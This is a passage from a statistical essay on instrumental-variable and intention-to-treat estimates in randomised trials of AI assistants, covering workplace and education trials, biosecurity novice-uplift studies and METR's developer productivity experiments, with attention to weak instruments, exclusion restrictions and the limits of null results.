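In the subgroup from low-index countries, the offer raised exam participation by 14.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 29.0. Dividing by take-up of 14.4% gives an effect on users of 103 percentage points, which is impossible. That contradicts the exclusion restriction, although chance could easily explain it. A first-stage F of 19 would pass most of the usual cut-offs.

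Nie and colleagues consider the exclusion restriction reasonable for exam scores. They compared students who were offered access but did not use it with the whole control group, and found a difference of 0.54 points, with a 90% interval of −0.79 to 1.87. This is weak evidence for the restriction, partly because the control group also includes students who would have used access if offered it. A direct effect of 0.54 points, divided by the 20% take-up among exam-takers, would account for 2.7 of the 4.49 points in the complier estimate. A direct effect at the top of the interval would account for all of it.

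### Alibaba's customer service agents

*Generative AI in Action* reports a much larger trial with a similar check. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it. On an average day they used a suggestion in 29% of their chats, but 18% never used one.

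The researchers used access as an instrument for the share of chats in which an agent used a suggestion. After adjusting for each agent's earlier record, they found that access raised that share by 25.4 percentage points (standard error 0.7), which implies a first-stage F of about 1,300. In the analysis of customer ratings, which exist for only some chats, the increase was 22.8 points and F was about 1,060.

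| Outcome | Effect of access (standard error) | Effect of use in all chats instead of none (standard error) | Effect of access on agents who never used it (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue (log) | −0.082 (0.012) | −0.323 (0.046) | 0.010 (0.019) |
| Chat duration (log) | −0.011 (0.005) | −0.042 (0.020) | −0.008 (0.008) |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 0.042 (0.018) | 0.184 (0.079) | 0.039 (0.030) |
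| Share of dissatisfied customers | −0.012 (0.005) | −0.054 (0.021) | −0.011 (0.008) |

Access cut the time to identify an issue by about 8%, or three seconds, and full use would cut it by about 28%. Access had no detectable effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

The last column tests the exclusion restriction, under which all four effects should be zero. None of the estimates is statistically significant, which the researchers take as support for the assumption. That conclusion is well founded for the time to identify an issue, where the estimate is close to zero and has the opposite sign. For ratings and dissatisfaction, the estimates are almost as large as the effects of access on everyone, and they are too noisy to establish or rule out a direct effect. If access raised every agent's rating by 0.039 regardless of use, almost none of the effect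 on ratings could be attributed to the suggestions.

A strong instrument also doesn't protect against other problems in an analysis. The paper reports that access raised ratings by 0.81 stars among the fifth of agents with the lowest past ratings (a t-statistic of 14) and lowered them by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth. For the lowest-rated fifth, who had averaged 2.2 out of 5, the IV estimate is a gain of 2.1 stars from using AI in every chat. Much of the estimated gain may be regression to the mean, since agents with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next. The lowest-rated agents with access improved by 0.80 stars in total, and access could account for nearly all of that only if similar agents without access had barely improved, which is unlikely.

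### Allowing for a bounded direct effect

Researchers who cannot defend the exclusion restriction exactly may still be able to say how large a direct effect could plausibly be. The 2026 *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* turns such a limit into a test that remains valid with a weak instrument. With one offer as the instrument, it works as follows:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest plausible direct effect of the offer, g.
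2. Choose a hypothesised effect of use, β₀, and calculate d − β₀p, where d is the ITT estimate and p is the difference in take-up. This is the direct effect that would reconcile β₀ with the data.
3. If it lies between −g and g, keep β₀.
4. Otherwise, measure how far it lies outside that range and divide by the usual AR standard error. Reject β₀ at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.96.

The test accepts a value for the effect of use if an ordinary AR test would accept it for at least one permitted direct effect. When g is zero, the two tests are the same.

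The test rejects an effect of zero when the ITT effect exceeds g by at least 1.96 standard errors. Alibaba's effect on the time to identify an issue meets this condition for any g up to 0.058, so a direct effect of nearly 6% would not change that result. The effect on ratings meets it only if g is below 0.007 stars, far less than the 0.039 estimated for agents who never used the assistant.

When the instrument is strong, the confidence set widens by g ÷ p at each end. With g at 0.02 stars, the interval for the effect of use on ratings widens from [0.03, 0.34] to [−0.06, 0.43]. A larger sample does not reduce this extra width, because it does not help distinguish a direct effect from an effect of use. Low take-up increases the extra width for the same reason that it magnifies the bias.

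The procedure is conservative. In large samples, if g is above zero and the instrument is not weak, a 5% test rejects the true effect at most 2.5% of the time, and it hardly ever does so if the true direct effect is well inside the permitted range. As with the ordinary AR test, the confidence set is unbounded when the first stage is not significant. The paper's exact guarantee assumes normally distributed errors with equal variances. One-sided noncompliance violates that assumption, but the same reasoning works in large samples with robust standard errors.

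In the paper's re-analysis of a retirement-saving study with a strong instrument, the new method and the conventional sensitivity analysis gave nearly identical results. In the quarter-of-birth study of schooling and wages, where the instruments were much weaker, the new confidence sets were considerably wider. The hard part in both cases is choosing g. A check like Alibaba's can help with that choice, provided researchers use the whole interval and do not treat an insignificant estimate as zero.

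### Two trials of a course assistant in Chile

The Stanford and Alibaba trials had low take-up and strong instruments. When people in both arms already use the system, take-up can be high and the instrument weak. Gallegos built an AI assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two trials with the course's students in 2025 (*Guidance Over Adoption*, 2026). University rules did not allow the course to deny anyone access, so the trials randomised emails about the assistant.

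In an encouragement trial before the midterm, 101 of 303 students received three emails promoting the assistant. In a guidance trial before the final exam, 140 of 289 students received three emails with prompts that made the assistant act as a tutor, set practice questions and check its own answers. The two treatment assignments were independent.

About half of the control group used the assistant in each trial, and the emails raised use by only 11 percentage points. The published standard errors imply a first-stage F of 3.4 in both trials. Other first stages were stronger. Encouragement raised the share of students who knew about the assistant by 21 points, from a base of 66%, which gives an F of about 21. Guidance raised the share who reported seeing the advice by 58 points, from a base of 35%, which gives an F of about 160.

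| | Encouragement trial, midterm | Guidance trial, final exam |
|---|---|---|
| ITT effect on grades, SD (standard error) | 0.053 (0.116) | 0.218 (0.100) |
| IV estimate for knowing about the assistant | 0.250 (0.537) | – |
| IV estimate for seeing the advice | – | 0.392 (0.175) |
| IV estimate for using the assistant | 0.477 (1.044) | Not reported |

In the encouragement trial, the usual 95% interval for the effect of using the assistant runs from −1.6 to 2.5 SD, but this overstates the trial's precision. The Anderson–Rubin (AR) confidence set, calculated from the published figures, contains every possible effect, so the trial provides no usable limit on the effect.

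Gallegos concludes that learning gains come less from adoption than from guidance. The trials offer only modest support for this comparison. With an 11-point difference in take-up, the encouragement trial would have needed about 5,000 students per arm to have 80% power to detect a 0.5 SD effect of use. The ITT effects in the two trials differ by 0.17 SD, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference is not significant either. The guidance result is better evidence on its own. Its p-value is 0.03, or 0.049 after correction for several measures of performance, and guidance also raised the pass rate by 13 points.

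Gallegos was right not to report the effect of use in the guidance trial. Dividing 0.218 by 0.109 would have given 2.0 SD, with an AR set that excludes zero but is unbounded in both directions. The emails were meant to change how students used the assistant, including those who would have used it anyway, so they clearly affected grades in ways other than through whether students used it. Students could also have pasted the prompts into other chatbots, since 95% of controls used some AI tool for studying.

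Seeing the advice is a more sensible treatment variable, but it also has problems. About 17% of controls said they had received emails that the course had not sent them, and another 17% said they got the advice from classmates. Both answers reduce the measured difference in exposure between the arms. Misreporting inflates the IV estimate. Sharing means that the estimate applies to a course in which about half the students received the advice, rather than one in which only a single student did.

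The encouragement trial has a similar problem. Its emails also reminded students who already knew about the assistant, and any extra use among them would be mistakenly counted as an effect of learning that it existed.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the college experiment

Licences were scarce in workplace trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings, and licence assignment was a strong instrument for use. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. About half the workers received a licence, and 38% of licence-holders used Copilot in an average week. Even counting only one week's use, the first-stage F would be about 1,800 if workers are independent.

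A licence cut the time spent reading email by 12.3 minutes a week (standard error 1.2), and the IV estimate for users is 31.2 minutes (3.1). Both estimates have a t-statistic of 10. The effect on the time to complete a document is smaller, and both t-statistics are 2.7.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), a fuller report on the experiment, covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms. It allows for similarity within firms, which matters because average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Differences between firms explain about a quarter of the variation in individual use. A rough calculation from that share gives a clustered F of about 450, so the instrument is still strong. The earlier standard errors allowed for correlation over nine weeks but not within firms, so the earlier t-statistic of 10 may be too high for reasons unrelated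 to the instrument.

The definition of use matters more here than the strength of the instrument. In the fuller report, a licence cut total time on email by 1.3 hours a week, and the IV estimate is 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Counting everyone who used it at least once would give about 1.4 hours, because more than 90% of licence-holders did so. The 3.6-hour estimate is probably too high because, as with other cut-offs for heavy use, time saved by lighter users inflates it. Measuring use as the share of weeks in which someone used Copilot avoids the cut-off and gives about 3.2 hours for use every week, or slightly more after allowing for controls who obtained licences.

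Take-up was higher in the experiment with 211 college students. Account logs showed that permission to use ChatGPT raised its use by 66 percentage points, which implies a first-stage F of about 200 if the arms were roughly equal. The ITT effect on the immediate test was 0.28 SD (p = 0.021), and the IV estimate was 0.41 SD (p = 0.022). Students with permission started with ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the others started with Google. At this level of take-up, the IV estimate would magnify any direct effect of that difference on scores by only about half.

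Clustering is a more serious concern. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, each of the eight time slots used two computer labs, one for each arm. The standard errors do not account for anything that affected a whole lab, such as a disturbance or an unusually helpful proctor.

### The trials side by side

The table uses published F-related figures where they exist and counts of users otherwise. The t-statistics come from published standard errors, p-values or intervals, except the IV figure for exam participation, which is calculated from the counts.

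| Trial and outcome | People (offered, control) | Take-up (offered, control) | First-stage F | ITT t | IV t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, exam participation | 3,581, 2,250 | 14%, 0% | 595 | −3.2 | −3.1 |
| Nie and colleagues, score among exam-takers | 1,579, 1,089 | 20%, 0% | 400 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| *Generative AI in Action*, time to identify the issue | 2,895, 3,045 | 29% of chats, 0% | 1,300 | −6.8 | −7.0 |
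| *Generative AI in Action*, customer rating | 2,895, 3,045 | 29% of chats, 0% | 1,060 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dillon and colleagues, time reading email | About 3,000 each | 38% a week, near 0% | 1,800 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, test score | About 105 each | 66%, 0% | 200 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gallegos, encouragement and midterm grade | 101, 202 | 62%, 51% | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
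| Gallegos, guidance and final grade | 140, 149 | 94%, 35% (saw the advice) | 160 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The ITT and IV t-statistics never differ by more than about 0.2, and no result is significant under IV but not under ITT. When F is in the hundreds, the identity linking the two statistics keeps them close unless the effect is very precisely estimated. The encouragement trial had an F of only 3.4, but its published figures imply a ρ of about 0.1, which is far too small to turn an ITT t-statistic of 0.5 into a significant IV result.

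## Biosecurity and developer trials used to judge AI risk

Companies and governments use some trials to judge whether AI could help people do dangerous things or speed up AI research. Four prominent trials report the effect of access to AI as their main result, without dividing it by take-up, so a weak instrument cannot have exaggerated that result. Their main problems are small samples, rare successes and, in one case, participants who would not work without AI.

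### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest of the biosecurity trials took place from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 77 people in the offered arm could use AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of a laboratory workflow.

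Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The one-sided test for whether AI helped gives P = 0.759.

Hong and colleagues report an intention-to-treat (ITT) effect, keeping everyone in the arm they were assigned to and counting people who dropped out as non-completers. They do not report an effect of use, but their records are good enough to approximate one. Usage logs show that 75 of the 77 people offered AI used it, and the other two withdrew within 48 hours without opening it. Firewalls blocked AI on the controls' study devices, so the researchers asked controls about use elsewhere. Four said they had used AI, 65 said they had not used it during the study, and seven did not answer.

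These counts imply a first-stage F of about 860, or about 350 if all seven controls whose AI use is unknown had used it. Dividing the ITT effect by the 92-point difference in take-up gives an effect of use of −1.5 points, with an interval from roughly −11 to 7.5. This is close to the ITT effect because almost everyone complied.

"Use" here means only that a participant used AI at least once. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that AI systems process). Hong and colleagues found that heavier users in the AI arm were not significantly more successful at one of the tasks, and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. This evidence is weak because people chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions. The estimate is also imprecise, with an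 odds ratio of 1.39 per standard deviation of use and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

### Nine completions and a strong instrument

The next table shows how precise this trial would have been at other levels of take-up. It assumes no control-arm use and keeps the standard error of the ITT effect at its actual value of 3.8 points.

| Users among the 77 people offered AI | Take-up | First-stage F | 95% margin of error for the effect of use |
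|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 4.2 | ±144 points |
| 8 | 10% | 8.9 | ±72 points |
| 19 | 25% | 25 | ±30 points |
| 39 | 51% | 79 | ±15 points |
| 58 | 75% | 235 | ±10 points |
| 75 | 97% | 2,888 | ±7.7 points |

(The margins come from dividing the ITT margin by take-up, which is a reasonable shortcut when the ITT effect is near zero. In the top two rows an AR interval would be wider still.)

Raising take-up from 75% to 97% multiplies F by 12 but narrows the margin by less than a quarter. Even if all 77 people had used AI, the margin would have been 7.5 points, which is larger than the control arm's completion rate. There were only nine completions in total, so two more in the AI arm would have reversed the sign of the result. By the same one-sided test, the AI arm would have needed 13 completions for a significant benefit over the control arm's five.

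The researchers had expected far more completions. They chose a sample size that would give the trial 90% power if 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm finished. Experts and experienced forecasters were less optimistic but still predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues estimated that, at the actual control rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. With a two-sided test, a trial would need about 320 people per arm to have 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% if everyone offered AI used it, and about 1,100 per arm if half did.

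Success was more common on the individual tasks. On one of them, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of controls succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The first comparison is more reliable because access to AI may have affected who kept attending. An IV estimate would raise the first difference from 13.6 to about 15 points but would not make it more significant.

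Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing that completions were rare. They estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes better use of the data than relying on the nine completions, but the interval still includes both a modest decrease in success and a large increase.

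### Novices at computers, and ten people in a laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5.

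The assignment was only partly random. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Another 47 people with programming experience did longer coding tasks, each in one randomly assigned condition. Alternation removes fixed differences in ability between people, but the evidence from the written tasks comes from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

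Controls were not allowed to use AI, including the AI summaries in Google search. The study's platform logged AI calls, but Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that controls used AI elsewhere. They think this unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Of those given access, 93.5% used AI for research. The paper's main estimate is the effect of access, and with take-up this high, the effect of use would be only slightly larger.

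The resources available to the control group matter as much as its compliance. AI made no significant difference on one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given both groups the published paper containing most of the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left little for AI to add.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers randomly gave five people ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five the internet alone. Four people in the AI group and three in the control group completed a three-day procedure within two attempts. A later laboratory test confirmed success for three of the four and two of the three. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised completion in the control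 group and left less room for AI to make a difference.

The pilot's report gives no figures for AI use in either group and compares them only by assigned access. The controls did so well that the pilot could not have produced a significant result. Even if all five people with AI had finished, the one-sided P value would have been 0.22. Yet if four of the five had used ChatGPT and no control had, the first-stage F would have been 20, above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 10.

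Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge the low power and argue that such studies should focus on describing how people use AI. Their pilot revealed problems that a success rate would miss, such as an earlier version of ChatGPT telling people to press red buttons that did not exist. But a comparison is still necessary when the decision depends on how much AI raises the chance of success.

### METR's trials of software developers

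Trials with software developers bear on a different risk, that AI could accelerate AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's first such trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on real projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

That is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and the effect of using it would be further from zero. If developers had used AI on 80% of the tasks where it was allowed and on none of the others, the slowdown from use would have been about 24%. If tasks were also independent, the first-stage F would have been about 490, so a weak instrument would not have been a concern.

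The tools in that trial date from February to June 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR published the results in February 2026:

| Experiment | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
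| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, which fits METR's belief that newer tools help more. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the later data unreliable for estimating the size of the effect because some developers and tasks were missing.

### Selection before randomisation

Some developers stayed out of METR's second experiment, or held back tasks from it, mainly because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

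This selection differs from noncompliance in its timing. A person who ignores an offer of AI has already entered the trial, and the other arm contains similar people, so IV can adjust for them. A developer who never joins, or a task that never enters the lottery, has no counterpart in either arm. If m is the share of tasks missing, then

average effect on all tasks = effect on submitted tasks + m × (effect on missing tasks − effect on submitted tasks)

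Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 60%, an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial estimates a saving of 10%, even with perfect compliance. A high F or an AR interval does not help, because both describe only the tasks that entered the trial.

The size of this bias is hard to estimate because METR's survey shows how many developers withheld tasks but not what share of tasks they withheld. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analysed the results and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made those predictions before they learned whether they could use AI, so the comparison within that group is still randomised. If a fifth of all tasks were missing and AI would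 have shortened them by 12%, the average speedup would rise only to about 7%. But one developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If the missing fifth were all like that, the average would be about 23%.

Some tasks also dropped out after randomisation. A few developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. The two groups of completed tasks therefore differ despite randomisation, and IV does not correct this either. Suppose tasks take two hours on average without AI, and the slowest tenth take eight. If developers abandon that slowest tenth whenever AI is forbidden, the remaining tasks average only 1.33 hours. An AI system that cuts the time for every task by 20%, to an average of 1.6 hours, would then appear to slow developers down by 20%.

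METR is considering several redesigns besides shorter, better-paid experiments. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. Randomising developers instead of tasks would have a similar benefit, but people would be more reluctant to join, since those in the control arm would have to work entirely without AI, and the trial would have less statistical power.

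METR's more recent evidence is not randomised. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This approach does not require developers to give up AI, so it avoids the problem of those who refuse. However, it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and other people at METR disagree with the modelling. A comparison over time also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the company. The estimate is nonetheless more relevant to AI in 2026 than a trial of early-2025 tools.

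### The effect of access or the effect of use

The effect a risk assessor needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to give a whole population access to a model needs the effect of access, which includes the many people who will ignore the model. The trial's ITT effect estimates this if take-up outside the trial would be similar. To assess the risk from an attacker who has sought out an AI system, the assessor needs the effect of use, because take-up is certain.

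Even a perfect estimate of the complier effect may not apply to that attacker, because the trials above recruited students, employees and developers. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, one researcher expected AI to be of little benefit to somebody who had never used generative AI, and possibly of more benefit after six months of practice. Another complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use a released model after several more years of learning. IV turns an effect of access into an effect of use only at the trial participants' level of skill, so it cannot estimate the effect of expert use.

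This gap probably matters more in the Active Site trial than the 3% of people who never opened the AI. In an essay that METR published, one of the trial's researchers points out that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them diagnose problems. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often beat novices with AI help. In both studies, people with full access may have got less out of the AI than a more practised user would.

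The comparison group also has to match the decision. In all three biosecurity studies, the comparison group had internet access from which the researchers had tried to exclude AI. This design is suited to estimating what AI adds in total. A company about to release a new model may instead need to know what that model adds to those already available, which none of the three studies measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many companies' risk thresholds refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the people in the baseline already have AI.

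An internet-only control group is also hard to maintain. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the controls probably cannot get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical safety tests of AI, warns that controls may use commercial AI tools "after hours". Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off, because longer and more realistic studies give controls more opportunities to use AI.

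### What a finding of no uplift can rule out

Low take-up in the treatment arm and AI use in the control arm both pull the intention-to-treat effect towards zero. In a safety test, an error in this direction is dangerous because a small, insignificant effect looks reassuring.

The table shows how often a trial the size of Active Site's would detect a benefit from AI use with a two-sided 5% test of the ITT effect. It assumes that no controls use AI, that 6.6% of them complete the workflow, and that using AI raises a person's chance of completing it fourfold, to 26.6%.

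| Take-up | First-stage F | Expected ITT effect | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2,888 | 19 points | 92% |
| 50% | 77 | 10 points | 50% |
| 25% | 26 | 5 points | 19% |
| 10% | 9 | 2 points | 8% |

At 25% take-up, the instrument passes the usual thresholds, yet the trial would fail to detect a fourfold increase about four times in five. At 10% take-up, a typical 95% interval for the ITT effect would run from about −6 to 10 points. The 10-point upper limit applies only to the effect of offering AI to people who mostly ignore it. Dividing by take-up gives an interval of about −64 to 104 points for the effect of use, which excludes almost no possible effect.

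Before claiming that AI provides no worrying uplift, an assessor should choose the largest acceptable effect of AI use, then check whether the upper limit of the confidence interval for the effect of use is below that threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly asks reports to state what an uplift study has the power to detect.

The METR essay gives a 15-point gain as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. In Active Site's 2025 trial, the upper limit for the effect of use is about 8 points, so a 15-point gain in completing the workflow is unlikely for similar novices using mid-2025 models. A gain of 6 or 7 points is compatible with the data and would double the completion rate. If thousands of people might attempt something harmful, a doubling would matter even though the change looks small in percentage points.

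According to the essay, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That was reasonable, since experts had predicted a 15-point difference and the interval excludes it. But the finding concerns only one route to harm, and a researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned against taking a null result on one route as evidence about the others. The finding also concerns models from mid-2025, and developers launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial.
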